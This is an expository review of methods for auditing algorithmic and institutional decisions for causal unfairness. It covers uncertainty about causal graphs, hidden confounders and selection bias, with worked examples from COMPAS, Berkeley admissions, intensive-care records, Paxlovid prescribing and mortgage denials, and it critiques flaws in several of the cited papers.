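*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, by Yoichi Chikahara, starts from a graph whose nodes are groups of variables. One group has an arrow to another if any variable in the first affects any variable in the second. An algorithm infers these arrows from the data, whereas in Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model, which also groups variables, the auditor decides which group may affect which. Inferring a graph of groups requires far fewer independence tests than inferring a graph of variables, so there are fewer chances for a test to give a wrong result.

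The grouping must not create a loop. If health and work affect each other over time, putting all health variables in one group and all work variables in another creates a loop between the two groups. Grouping the variables by date avoids this.

The direction of some links between groups may still be unknown, so the method considers several possible sets of confounders. It lists the sets of groups that could be the direct causes of the protected attribute, and adds further groups to a set where necessary. If the assumptions hold, adjusting for at least one of these sets is correct for the true graph. The training procedure estimates unfairness with each set and penalises the model for the largest estimate.

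An auditor can use the same list. In the invented case, adjusting for nothing gives an effect of 26 points, and adjusting for work history gives 10. The largest value is the right target for training, since a model that keeps it small is fair whichever graph is true. An auditor also needs the smallest, because reporting only the largest would present one possibility as the finding. The system passes under every graph if the largest effect is within the tolerance, and it fails under every graph if the smallest is outside it. With a tolerance of 5 points, the employer in the invented case fails whichever way the arrow points, because even the smallest effect is 10 points.

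The evidence that grouping helps is moderate. In simulations with 45 variables in 15 groups and linear effects, grouping left an average unfairness of 0.020, against 0.040 for the 2024 method of Zuo and colleagues, with almost the same prediction error. The result for grouping varied a lot between datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.036. Chikahara also deliberately tried groupings that created a loop. With five or ten groups, the resulting model was no fairer than one that left out the protected attribute.

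The tests on real data are harder to interpret. The method had the lowest unfairness on OULAD, a dataset of 32,593 students in which disability is the protected attribute. But each variable in OULAD formed its own group, so grouping can't explain the result. Nobody knows the true graphs for these datasets, so Chikahara measured unfairness with graphs from earlier papers, and the scores are wrong if those graphs are wrong.

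### Repeating the audit under many graphs

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, by Valério, Zerva and colleagues, is about auditing an existing classifier. Its procedure has six steps:

1. State the constraints. The auditor specifies a time order and any arrows that must or must not appear.
2. Resample the records. Each resample is as large as the original dataset, but some people appear in it several times and others not at all. Valério and colleagues usually draw 100.
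3. Run a discovery algorithm on each resample. They use BOSS, which searches for the ordering of the variables that gives the best-scoring graph. Each run produces a partially directed graph.
4. List every fully directed graph that each of these allows, and put them all in one collection.
5. Compute counterfactuals. For each graph, fit linear equations, change each person's protected attribute, recompute everything downstream and give the new record to the classifier.
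6. Report an interval. Calculate the result under each graph, then give the average and the range that covers the middle 95% of the graphs.

The main result is the positive switch rate:

Positive switch rate = (people refused in reality but accepted in the counterfactual) / (people refused in reality)

Resampling shows how much the audit's result depends on which people happen to be in the data. Listing the possible graphs accounts for the arrow directions that no amount of data would settle.

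Valério and colleagues first tested this on 1,000 simulated records with a protected attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂. The classifiers used only the features as inputs. The table gives the results for gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees.

| Constraints | Average switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.210 | 0 to 0.678 |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 0.595 | 0.503 to 0.712 |
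| No arrow from A to X₁ (false) | 0.003 | 0 to 0.048 |

With the correct time order, more than half of the refusals change to approvals. Forbidding one arrow that belongs in the graph reduces the estimated discrimination to almost zero. The interval in that row is also the narrowest of the three, so an auditor can't treat a narrow interval as evidence that the constraints were right.

The first row is closer to a mixture of two answers than to a moderate effect measured imprecisely. The 100 resamples produced 327 graphs from only two equivalence classes. Those totals are consistent with the algorithm linking the variables in a chain in 91 resamples (three possible graphs each) and linking every pair in the other nine (six each). In a chain with X₁ in the middle, A affects the features in only one of the three graphs. Across all 327 graphs, A comes first in exactly a third. The switch rate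 is about 0.6 in those graphs and zero in most of the others, so the average is about 0.2.

That third is not a probability, since most of the graphs show no effect only because there are more ways to draw A later in the chain than to draw it first. An audit would be clearer if it grouped the graphs by the effect they imply. With 2,000 applicants, the sampling error in the invented case is roughly 4 points either way, so the total effect is 22 to 30 points under the disability-first graph and 6 to 14 under the unemployment-first graph. A single interval from 6 to 30 would include values such as 18, which neither graph supports.

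Valério and colleagues also calculate how much the graphs disagree. If an arrow appears in a share p of the graphs, its entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). They average this over all the arrows that appear in at least one graph and scale it so that 0 means complete agreement and 1 means that every arrow appears in half of the graphs. They suggest that the data support a new constraint if adding it lowers this number, but not if adding it raises the number.

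Their own results contradict this in both directions. In the simulation, the entropy for A and the variables it affects was 0.61 with no constraints, 0.37 with the correct time order, and lowest, at 0.26, with the false constraint. On the Adult census data, the entropy for sex and the variables it affects rose from 0.65 to 0.76 when they placed age, sex, race and native country before everything else and forbade links among those four. That rise is not a reason to reject the time order, since education does not cause a person's sex.

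The constraints also changed the Adult finding, from no discrimination with high uncertainty to unfairness to women with high confidence. That confidence comes from only ten resamples and 16 graphs, which is very few for a 95% interval. The published table also lists 29 different equivalence classes for those ten resamples, which must be an error because each resample produces only one.

### Why the COMPAS interval has no width

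Using COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants, Valério and colleagues trained classifiers to predict, without race as an input, who would reoffend within two years. Among the white defendants whom the gradient boosting classifier predicted would not reoffend, 28.8% would have been predicted to reoffend had they been Black. Both ends of the 95% interval, taken over 352 graphs, round to 28.8%.

The graphs themselves were not that certain. Adding the constraints raised the entropy for race and the variables it affects from 0.26 to 0.33. Two features of the set-up probably explain why the range was narrower than expected.

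The constraints place race, age and sex before all other variables and forbid any link among the three. Race therefore has no causes in any graph, and the graphs differ mostly in the arrows among the five later variables (three counts of juvenile offences, the number of prior convictions and the severity of the charge). Those arrows determine the route by which race affects, say, prior convictions, but they barely change the total effect, and only the total effect influences the classifier's output.

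The choice of classifier also affects the interval. A decision tree changes its output only when a variable crosses a threshold, so slightly different counterfactual records often get the same prediction. Logistic regression responds smoothly to every change, and its interval on the same graphs was 0.245 to 0.291.

The interval also doesn't reflect uncertainty about the link between race and age, because all 352 graphs omit it. In Binkytė and colleagues' analysis of COMPAS, reversing the arrow between the two turned a disadvantage into an advantage. Forbidding the link is defensible, but race and age are associated in the data, and none of the graphs can represent that association.

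It also leaves out hidden causes, which require a different kind of bound. The linear equations can produce impossible values. If being white lowers the predicted number of prior convictions, a Black defendant with none would have a negative number in the counterfactual where the defendant is white, and the classifier's training data contain no such records.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* uses a graph that rules out any effect of race on the COMPAS score and allows no links among race, age and sex. The paper examines the official score, while Valério and colleagues examine classifiers they trained themselves, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. Still, one auditor could report a large effect of race and another could report none, and both would appear very sure.

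A sensible precaution is to repeat the audit with each debatable constraint removed or reversed and to publish the results side by side. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) presents a more aggressive method, which alters a learned graph step by step to look for a version under which a fairness practice, such as training on all available features, stops working. An auditor could search in the same way for the smallest plausible change that would overturn a finding. If the search runs out of time without finding one, such a change may still exist.

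### Recording how far a finding depends on the graph

These qualifications are easy to lose when an analyst's results reach a manager or a regulator. Zanna and colleagues propose attaching a form called a Causal Card to each causal finding. It records the decision and the exact claim, the graphs considered, the main assumptions and known omissions, whether the finding holds under the alternatives, its status ("stable", "assumption-sensitive" or "unresolved"), and how the institution responded. The status applies to a claim rather than to a graph, so one audit can contain all three.

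For the invented case, the entries might look like this:

| Claim | Disability-first graph | Unemployment-first graph | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direct effect of disability is 10 points | True | True | Stable |
| Disability lowers the invitation rate by at least 10 points | True | True | Stable |
| Disability lowers the invitation rate by 26 points | True | False | Assumption-sensitive |
| Disability causes the gaps in work history | True | False | Unresolved |

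The wording of a claim can change its status. Here, the claim of "26 points" becomes stable when weakened to "at least 10 points." "Stable" refers only to the alternatives on the card. Both graphs assume no hidden causes, so a hidden cause could undermine even the claims in the first two rows.

Zanna and colleagues don't draw a sharp line between the other two labels, "assumption-sensitive" and "unresolved". They give their own example, based on three graphs learned from the Adult data, the combined label "assumption-sensitive / unresolved". An auditor could call a claim assumption-sensitive if they can name the assumption and give the answer under each version of it, and reserve "unresolved" for questions that the evidence can't decide, such as which version is true.

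The cards are a proposal, and Zanna and colleagues haven't tested whether auditors or managers would use them properly or whether they would stop qualifications from being dropped. They also offer no general rule for deciding which graphs are plausible enough to include. This gap is serious because almost any finding becomes unresolved if someone adds enough far-fetched graphs.

### Whether "unresolved" is a usable finding

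Calling a finding indeterminate, without saying more, gives an employer or a regulator nothing to act on. Zanna and colleagues therefore want auditors to state what remains unresolved, why it matters to the claim, and what further evidence could help. In the invented case, the auditor doesn't know whether the gaps came before or after the disability, and the answer determines whether disability accounts for 10 or 26 points. Knowing when each disability began, even for a sample of applicants, would help to answer this. These details make the finding usable, because the employer has at least 10 points to explain either way and everyone knows what evidence to look for next.

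Who benefits from an "unresolved" finding depends on what happens by default. If a system stays in use until someone proves discrimination, the finding helps the employer. If the employer must show that the system is fair before using it, the finding protects applicants by keeping the system out of use. Zanna and colleagues expect institutions to play down uncertainty when they want approval and to stress it when they want to delay a remedy.

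An employer that gains from doubt can create it by supplying too few records, declining to ask when disabilities began, or hiring an expert to propose another graph. The auditor can make this harder by fixing the list of graphs and the tolerance before seeing any results, and by requiring evidence for any graph proposed later. People may gradually come to treat an unresolved finding as a pass, so it should have an expiry date and name the person responsible for collecting the missing evidence.

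The institution also has to decide what to do in the meantime. The options on the card include monitoring, restricted use and changes to the system, and Zanna and colleagues argue that uncertainty about serious harm can justify precaution. Some precautions work whichever graph is true. If the employer stopped penalising gaps in work history, the difference in invitation rates would fall from 26 points to 10 under both graphs. The employer would lose a criterion that may help predict job performance, but it could act before anyone settles the direction of the arrow.

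## Unmeasured causes and selection, especially in clinical records

The two graphs in the invented screening case differ in one arrow, but both leave out any outside cause that affects more than one column of the table. Suppose motivation helps people stay in work and also leads the screening system to rate them more highly. Both graphs are then wrong, and drawing more graphs of the same three variables won't help. This problem is severe in clinical records, because doctors act on things they notice but don't write down, and the records cover only people who reached a doctor.

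### What data can and can't rule out

Collecting more applications could not show that hidden factors like motivation are absent. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables can reproduce any table. The disability-first graph is of this kind, so its perfect fit to the employer's records is no evidence that it is complete. It would fit just as well with a hidden cause added. The auditor needs a different kind of data, such as results from an experiment or a new column that records the suspected cause.

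Data can, however, refute a graph that omits arrows. If the system ignored disability and there were no hidden causes, applicants with the same work history would have the same chance of an invitation, whether or not they were disabled. The employer's records contradict this, since the two groups' invitation rates are 60% and 50% among people with an unbroken history.

Data can refute some causal graphs even if the graphs allow for hidden causes. Suppose an employer, like the two described earlier, lets applicants choose between a written and an oral test. 80% of non-disabled applicants take the written test and are hired, while 30% of disabled applicants take it and are rejected. If disability has no direct effect on hiring, at least 80% of people would be hired after a written test and at least 30% would be rejected after one. These shares add up to 110%, which is impossible, so disability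 must affect the decision directly. The argument covers any hidden trait that affects both the choice of test and the decision, as long as the trait is equally common in both groups.

In symbols, if the protected attribute has no direct effect, every value w of the mediator must satisfy

P(w, Y = 1 | a₁) + P(w, Y = 0 | a₀) ≤ 1

and the same with the groups swapped. Judea Pearl derived these "instrumental-variable inequalities" in 1995.

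### The Berkeley admissions data again

In 1973 Berkeley's graduate school admitted 44.2% of its 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of its 4,321 female applicants. (The 14-point gap mentioned earlier is for the six largest departments.) In 1975 Peter Bickel and two co-authors found that the gap largely disappeared within departments, because women tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into. They concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination. Textbooks usually present this as an example of mediation, in which sex affects admission only through the choice of department.

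The statistician William Kruskal objected at the time that this comparison could be misleading if a hidden variable, such as the applicant's state of residence, influenced both department choice and admission. Binkyte and colleagues raise a similar concern that involves sex directly. Given social expectations, a woman who applies to a technical field is likely to be more motivated than the average male applicant, so equal admission rates within a department could conceal discrimination against better-prepared women.

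Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) took up Kruskal's objection in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*. They tested the hypothesis that sex has no direct effect on admission, using a model in which hidden factors may affect both the choice of department and the admission decision, but not sex. They applied Pearl's inequalities to records from the six largest departments. From those records they drew a million plausible sets of true admission and application rates, and none violated the inequalities.

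They call the question of whether Berkeley was fair "undecidable" because the data are compatible with models both with and without direct discrimination. The textbook conclusion depends on assuming that no hidden cause links department choice to admission, and nothing in the records supports that assumption.

These records could hardly have failed the test. It checks two sums for each department, which together equal the fraction of all female applicants who applied there plus the fraction of all male applicants who did. Bhadane and colleagues report that every sum was below 0.4, so the two fractions total less than 0.8 for each department. A department would therefore have passed even if it had admitted every man and rejected every woman. A more sophisticated test wouldn't help, because Bhadane and colleagues also prove that, with two groups and a yes-or-no decision, any data satisfying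 the inequalities can come from some model without direct discrimination.

A hidden cause could explain a total exclusion of women only if every woman who chose the department were unqualified and every man who chose it were qualified, which nobody would believe. Allowing hidden causes of unlimited strength therefore concedes far too much. It seems more useful to ask how strong they would have to be to explain the disparity.

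The same paper gives an example from a large Dutch university, where 6.57% of male doctoral students and 3.68% of female ones graduated with distinction, and the difference persisted within academic fields. This implies a direct effect of sex if there are no hidden causes, but the verdict is again "undecidable" if hidden causes of any strength are allowed.

### Who gets into the records

Hidden causes are a bigger problem when they also affect who appears in the data. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have the same infection. In each group, 200 cases are severe and 800 are mild, and every severe case reaches hospital. Group A has good primary care, which handles most of the mild cases, so only 200 mild cases reach hospital. Group B has little primary care, so all 800 of its mild cases reach hospital.

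| Hospital patients | Group A | Group B, equal treatment | Group B, worse treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Mild cases | 200 | 800 | 800 |
| Death rate, severe | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| Death rate, mild | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Death rate overall | 20% | 14% | 20% |

If the hospital treats both groups equally well, group B's patients still appear to do 6 points better. If it treats group B worse, adding 6 points to their risk of death at each level of severity, the two groups' overall death rates are equal.

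Reaching hospital is a collider here, because group and severity both affect it. Severe cases make up 20% of each group, but 50% of group A's hospital patients and only 20% of group B's. An auditor with accurate records of severity could compare equally ill patients and get the right answer despite this difference. If the doctors knew how ill each patient was but the auditor did not, ten times as many hospital records would make the estimate more precise but still wrong. Data on how many people in each group fell ill would help more.

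Selection bias also occurs outside medicine. Binkyte and colleagues describe hiring data that come mainly from labour union records. Being hired and holding liberal views both make a person more likely to appear in those records, so politics and hiring are correlated in the data even if employers don't care about politics. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Fragility of Fairness* that the protected attribute almost always affects whether a person is included in a dataset. They argue that ordinary causal graphs therefore can't correctly represent most of the datasets used in fairness research.

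### Race and survival in intensive care

*An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025), a large clinical audit, encountered a problem much like the one in the invented hospital. It examined deaths in hospital after admission to intensive care. The Australian data cover 1,035,890 patients at 181 hospitals between 2018 and 2024, of whom 38,736 were Indigenous. The US data cover 38,844 Black and white patients at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, of whom 4,640 were Black.

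They used the standard fairness model, with age, sex and, in Australia, a postcode-based measure of socioeconomic status as confounders. The mediators were chronic health, the reason for admission and the severity of the illness. The Australian severity score is itself a predicted risk of death. The table shows how much each part adds to the minority group's death rate, compared with the majority's.

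| Percentage points | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious effect | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| Indirect effect | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Direct effect | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Overall gap | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The overall gaps have opposite signs in the two countries, but each of the three parts has the same sign in both. Minority patients arrived with worse chronic health and more often as emergencies, which raised their death rate. They were also younger, by an average of 13.6 years in Australia and 6.3 in Boston, which lowered it. The direct effect is odd, because among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those from the minority group were more likely to survive.

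Plečko and colleagues doubt that biology explains the minority patients' survival advantage. It appeared among patients admitted for medical reasons but not among surgical patients, and the two minority populations have very different ancestry. Unrecorded poverty is also an unlikely explanation, since it would probably lower minority patients' survival. They suspect selection into intensive care. If minority patients have less access to primary care, more of them end up in intensive care with conditions that earlier treatment would have prevented, and these cases are less severe than the records suggest.

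The Australian database covers 98% of the country's intensive care units, which made it possible to compare admissions with census figures. After adjustment for age, Indigenous people were 182% more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 79% more likely to enter after emergency surgery, but 14% less likely to enter after elective surgery. Across twelve combinations of age and admission type, their survival advantage tended to be larger where their excess in admissions was larger, with a correlation of 0.45. Indigenous patients who survived were also more likely to return to intensive care, which does not suggest they were healthier to begin with.

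This is decent but indirect evidence for selection, because the study has no data on anyone's use of primary care. More illness in the Indigenous population would also raise admissions, without making the admitted patients any less ill, and Plečko and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't account for how common each disease is. Admissions for emergency surgery were also much higher, but the survival advantage was not pronounced, which doesn't fit the selection explanation very well.

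Needing intensive care at 50 instead of 65 is a disadvantage, and poor health and poor access to care probably explain why the minority patients were so young. Calling the effect of age "spurious" hides this. An auditor who looked only at the signs of the effects would have reported that intensive care favours minority patients and that their youth is a further advantage. Plečko and colleagues make the same point, and warn against inferring discrimination, or its absence, from the sign of an effect. They used the admission ratios to map where Indigenous people are most over-represented in intensive care. In one outback region, Indigenous people were up to ten times as likely as others to be admitted.

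### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Even complete patient records can mislead if they measure the wrong outcome. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors, gives the best-known example, a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program used predicted medical costs as a measure of need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and co-authors estimated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

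An auditor who checked the program's predictions against actual costs could have found nothing wrong. In a causal graph, need and cost are separate variables, and race affects cost through access to care even when need is the same. If the dataset records cost but not need, the auditor has to notice the omission.

Fawkes and colleagues measured how much such errors matter, mainly for statistical fairness measures rather than causal ones. They trained three kinds of classifier on 14 standard datasets and calculated how far each measure could move under three types of error:

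- The recorded outcome differs from the one of interest, as with cost and need.
- The data leave out part of the population.
- The organisation's other policies affect the outcome, as when a bank's interest rates affect who repays.

Demographic parity (no unadjusted gap between groups) was the most robust. Predictive parity, which requires that people with the same prediction have the outcome equally often in each group, was the least robust overall, though the ranking varied between datasets.

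Suppose a system flags 100 out of 1,000 people in each group, and 60 of those flagged are recorded as having the illness. If 1% of the outcome labels in one group are wrong, all ten errors could fall among the people flagged, so the true share of them who are ill could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Demographic parity doesn't use the outcome, so wrong labels can't change it.

These are worst cases, but even small problems in the data can make them severe. For one classifier trained on the Adult census data, 5% wrong labels combined with 5% missing people were enough to raise the upper bound on unequal error rates to its maximum possible value. Fawkes and colleagues also tested a few causal measures, including the total effect and counterfactual fairness. When selection left people out of the data, the possible error in these measures grew in proportion to the share of people missing.

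### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption that there are no hidden causes with the assumption that their strength is below some limit, and recalculates the result as that limit rises. The auditor has to choose the limit, because the data don't determine it.

The disability-first graph shows how this works. An unbroken history appears to be worth 40 points. Suppose k of those points really come from motivation, which is equally common in both groups and matters equally in both. Disabled applicants who kept an unbroken history despite their disability are then more motivated, on average, than non-disabled applicants with the same history. Comparing the two understates the direct effect. Because the groups' shares of unbroken histories differ by 40 points, the corrected figures are

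Direct effect = 10 + 0.4k

Indirect effect = 16 − 0.4k

With k = 10, the direct effect is 14 points and the indirect effect is 12. The total stays at 26 because this kind of hidden cause changes only how the total is split between the two effects.

To choose a sensible k, the auditor can leave out a factor the employer did record and see how the results change. Suppose leaving out qualifications would make an unbroken history look 5 points more valuable. A hidden factor as strong as qualifications would then give k = 5 and a direct effect of 12 points. The auditor can also calculate the k at which the direct effect disappears. Here that is k = −25, so the hidden factor would have to be five times as strong as qualifications and work in the opposite direction. An employer who attributes the effect to a hidden factor would have to say what that factor might be.

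Niki Kilbertus and co-authors developed this idea for counterfactual fairness in 2019. They let the background factors of a structural causal model be correlated, as an unmeasured cause such as motivation would make them, and search for the greatest unfairness possible for correlations up to a chosen limit. Their method covers linear and nonlinear relationships, but it assumes that the background factors are added to the rest of each equation.

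The bounds mentioned earlier from *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, by Schröder and co-authors, place fewer restrictions on the equations. They allow for separate hidden causes behind the direct, indirect and spurious effects, and use a parameter, Γ, to limit how strong those causes can be. Γ = 1 means no hidden causes, and the bounds widen as Γ rises.

An auditor has to check that the method covers the hidden cause in question. Bhadane and colleagues point out that the hidden causes in Schröder and co-authors' model affect the protected attribute. In the Berkeley case, an applicant's technical skill affects the choice of department and the admission decision but not the applicant's sex, so bounds from this model would not answer Kruskal's objection. The same applies to an illness whose severity the doctor knows but doesn't record, unless it also affects the protected attribute.

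### Who received Paxlovid

Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, used sensitivity analysis to examine access to Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19. They asked whether patients who would die without the drug were equally likely to get it regardless of race. This comparison avoids having to imagine changing a patient's race, but it requires knowing who would have died untreated, which nobody can observe in a patient who took the drug.

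They addressed this by using the records of 87,584 patients from before the drug existed to estimate the risk of death without treatment. They then studied who received the drug among 77,412 later patients. All were outpatients who met the official criteria for treatment. The method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics faced the same untreated risk in both periods, and that the mix of patients who would die without treatment stayed the same within each racial group.

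| Group | Received Paxlovid | Died, before Paxlovid |
|---|---|---|
| White | 12.7% | 1.2% |
| Black | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| Asian | 15.7% | 1.0% |

Black patients had the highest death rate before the drug became available and the lowest treatment rate afterwards. This looks like strong evidence of discrimination, but doctors may have known things about individual patients that aren't in the records.

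Unless we assume some limit on what the doctors knew, the data here don't narrow down how many of the patients who needed the drug received it. Of 1,000 white patients, about 127 received the drug and about 12 would have died without it. Those 12 could all be among the 127, or none of them could. The method is more informative when need is common. Byun and colleagues give the example of 100 patients of whom 90 would die untreated. If 50 receive treatment, at least 40 of them must be among the 90.

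They therefore introduced a limit, γ. Among patients with the same records, those who would die untreated may be up to γ times more or less likely to receive the drug than those who would survive. If t is the share of such patients who receive the drug and r is their untreated risk of death, the treatment rate among those who would die lies between

t / (r + γ(1 − r)) and t / (r + (1 − r)/γ)

With γ = 1, both limits equal t. As γ rises, the intervals for different groups widen until they overlap. The intervals for Black and white patients did not overlap up to γ = 1.11, and those for Black and Asian patients did not overlap up to 1.21. These thresholds allow for sampling error. Without that allowance, putting the overall rates for Black and white patients into the formula gives a threshold of about 1.26.

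Byun and colleagues judged whether 1.11 is large by comparing it with the influence of diabetes, a known risk factor for severe COVID-19. They trained a model to predict who received the drug, then switched diabetes on and off in each patient's record. The predicted chance of treatment never changed by more than a factor of 1.09. They conclude that a hidden factor would need more influence than diabetes to explain the racial gap.

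The gap between 1.09 and 1.11 is small, and diabetes is an undemanding benchmark. A doctor's overall impression of how ill someone is could easily affect treatment by more than 9%. The analysis adjusted for only seven characteristics (age, diabetes, obesity and four heart, lung or circulatory conditions) and did not adjust for vaccination.

However, the formula assumes the worst case in both groups at once. The gap would close at γ = 1.11 only if doctors favoured the Black patients in most danger and passed over the white patients in most danger. If they favoured the patients in most danger equally in both groups, both treatment rates would rise together and the gap would remain. The finding is therefore probably more robust than the threshold suggests.

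It also doesn't show where the gap arose. The seven characteristics don't include the clinic, so the gap could exist because doctors treated their own patients unequally or because Black patients went to clinics that prescribed less. Byun and colleagues excluded sites that treated fewer than 10% of eligible patients, in case those sites were under-reporting. If some of those sites really prescribed very little and served mostly Black patients, the true gap was larger than the one in the table.

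## Estimating causal effects from lending records

US mortgage lenders must report their applications, including each applicant's race, under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). Anyone can download most of these records, so outsiders can audit mortgages more easily than other loans. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026), a working paper by a credit-union executive, uses the records to estimate how much of the racial gap in denials comes directly from race and how much comes through applicants' finances.

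### A denial gap split in two

The study covers 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase loans in New York State in 2022. Each ended in either a loan or a denial.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 82,721 | 6,744 |
| Denied | 9.5% | 17.0% |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Loan as a share of property value | 79.0% | 86.7% |
| Average income | $204,500 | $143,600 |
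| Minority share of local population | 27.2% | 57.7% |

In Rajamanickam's graph, the mediators are the debt-to-income ratio, the loan-to-value ratio, income and credit score. The confounders are the median income and minority share of the applicant's census tract, a small area defined for census statistics.

The raw gap in denials is 7.5 percentage points, and the estimated total effect of race is 7.9. Of this, 1.9 points are direct, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 3.6, and 6.1 are indirect, with an interval from 4.1 to 8.0. (The parts don't sum exactly because of rounding.)

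Rajamanickam also divides the indirect effect among the mediators, attributing 2.4 points to the debt-to-income ratio, 1.6 to credit score, 1.4 to income and 0.7 to loan-to-value. These figures are less reliable because they come from multiplying race's association with each mediator by that mediator's association with denial, then scaling the results to add up to 6.1. A lower income automatically raises the debt-to-income ratio, so some of the 2.4 points may be an effect of income.

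### How the estimator works

The study uses the mediation formulas, with white applicants as the reference group. The direct effect is the difference in denial rates between Black and white applicants with the same finances and tract characteristics, averaged over white applicants' finances. The indirect effect uses only Black applicants' denial rates, so the two effects add up to the total.

To estimate the direct effect, an auditor needs the denial rate that Black applicants would face if they had white applicants' finances. Suppose 80% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants have low debt, and lenders deny 10% of Black applicants with low debt and 30% of those with high debt. The auditor can use a regression to predict Black applicants' denial rate at each debt level, then average those rates using white applicants' shares, which gives 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. Alternatively,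 the auditor can weight each low-debt Black applicant by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each high-debt one by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which also gives a denial rate of 14%.

With half a dozen variables, many of them continuous, both approaches need statistical models, and either model may be wrong. Rajamanickam therefore uses augmented inverse probability weighting, which adds a weighted average of the regression's errors to the regression's estimate. This estimator is doubly robust, because wrong weights don't bias it if the regression is right, and the added errors correct the regression's mistake if the weights are right. The study also uses cross-fitting, which makes predictions for each fifth of the applicants with models fitted only to the other four fifths. Neither technique protects against bias from a variable missing from the data.

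The formula printed in the paper reverses the sign of the corrections. If the regression puts Black applicants' denial rate 1 percentage point too low, the uncorrected estimate of the direct effect is also 1 point too low, and the printed formula subtracts another point instead of adding one. Anyone replicating the study should check whether the software makes the same mistake.

The paper describes flexible machine-learning models, but its results come from logistic regressions on a sample of 30,000 applications. If the sample kept the original racial mix, it included only about 2,260 Black applicants. Using all 89,465 records would narrow the interval for the direct effect to roughly 0.8 to 2.9 points if the estimate stayed the same. Rajamanickam reports that the calculation takes under a minute on a laptop, so computing time was hardly an obstacle to using the full dataset.

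### Are hidden causes of finances harmless?

The mediation formulas are valid only if no hidden cause affects both the mediators and the decision. Rajamanickam accepts that lending violates this assumption. For instance, disinvestment in a neighbourhood can leave people with more debt and also lead to biased appraisals that cause denials. The paper's central claim is that the formulas are still valid if they are interpreted as interventional effects.

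An interventional direct effect compares the denial rates that Black and white applicants would have if every applicant's finances were drawn at random from those of white applicants in similar tracts. It doesn't require cross-world independence, because it doesn't depend on the finances that a particular Black applicant would have had if white. According to Rajamanickam, hidden causes of finances and denial also don't bias its estimate, provided they are unrelated to race among people from similar tracts.

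A hypothetical lender shows that this is wrong. Half of the applicants of each race have no credit history, and the public records don't show which ones. The lender denies every applicant without a history and approves everyone else. Race and debt don't affect any decision, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero. But people without a credit history find it harder to borrow, so fewer of them have high debts. Among white applicants, 20% of those without a history have high debts, compared with 60% of those with one. Among Black applicants, the figures are 60% and 80%.

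| Per 1,000 applicants | High debt | Of whom denied | Low debt | Of whom denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 100 (25%) | 600 | 400 (67%) |
| Black | 700 | 300 (43%) | 300 | 200 (67%) |

The formula for the direct effect gives

0.4 × (300/700 − 100/400) + 0.6 × (200/300 − 400/600) = +7.1 points

The formula also gives an indirect effect of −7.1 points. An auditor would report direct discrimination even though the lender ignores race. The error can also go the other way. Suppose the hidden trait is unstable earnings, which raises the chance of high debt from 20% to 60% among white applicants and from 60% to 80% among Black applicants. The lender again denies everyone with the trait and nobody else. The formula now gives a direct effect of −7.1 points.

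Both examples satisfy every condition that Rajamanickam states. The proof goes wrong when it replaces the denial rate that white applicants would have if they were all given high debts with the rate among white applicants who actually have high debts. In the table, the first rate is 50% and the second is 25%. The two are guaranteed to be equal only if no hidden cause affects both debt and denial.

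The literature on interventional effects doesn't support the claim either. VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins proposed these effects in 2014 for a different problem, in which the protected attribute affects a confounder of the mediator and the decision. For example, race might affect schooling, and schooling might affect both finances and loan denial. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) explains that natural indirect effects are not identifiable when such a confounder exists, and that even a well-run randomised experiment can't rule one out. Interventional effects can still be identified, but only if the auditor records schooling and adjusts for it.

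Course slides from the University of Washington list three conditions for this, two of which match those in Rajamanickam's paper. The paper leaves out the third. Among people with the same protected attribute and recorded confounders, the mediator must be unrelated to how they would respond to it.

Rajamanickam credits the approach to Díaz and Hejazi's *Causal mediation analysis for stochastic interventions* (2019). But Díaz and Hejazi explicitly exclude cases where the exposure affects a confounder of the mediator and outcome. They guarantee that the direct effect is identifiable in experiments that randomise both the exposure and the mediator. Randomising people's finances, the mediator here, would remove any hidden cause of them. *Nonparametric causal mediation analysis for stochastic interventional (in)direct effects* (2020) calls the exclusion of confounders affected by the exposure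 a serious shortcoming and develops alternative effects that avoid it.

Such confounders are probably the norm in lending. *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points*, a guide for health researchers, says they can "almost always" be expected, because socioeconomic circumstances affect nearly every part of life. Race in the United States has similarly broad effects.

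Rajamanickam also calls the 1.9 points a conservative lower bound on the natural direct effect, assuming that worse finances never help an applicant. The lender that rejects people without a credit history satisfies this assumption, since debt doesn't affect its decisions. The supposed lower bound for that lender is 7.1 points, although the true effect is zero.

So the 1.9-point estimate could be too high or too low. Hidden causes that raise both debt and denials, such as disinvestment, would tend to make it too low. Missing credit histories would tend to make it too high. Low savings would also tend to make it too high if they are more common among Black applicants, because the study's variables don't include savings.

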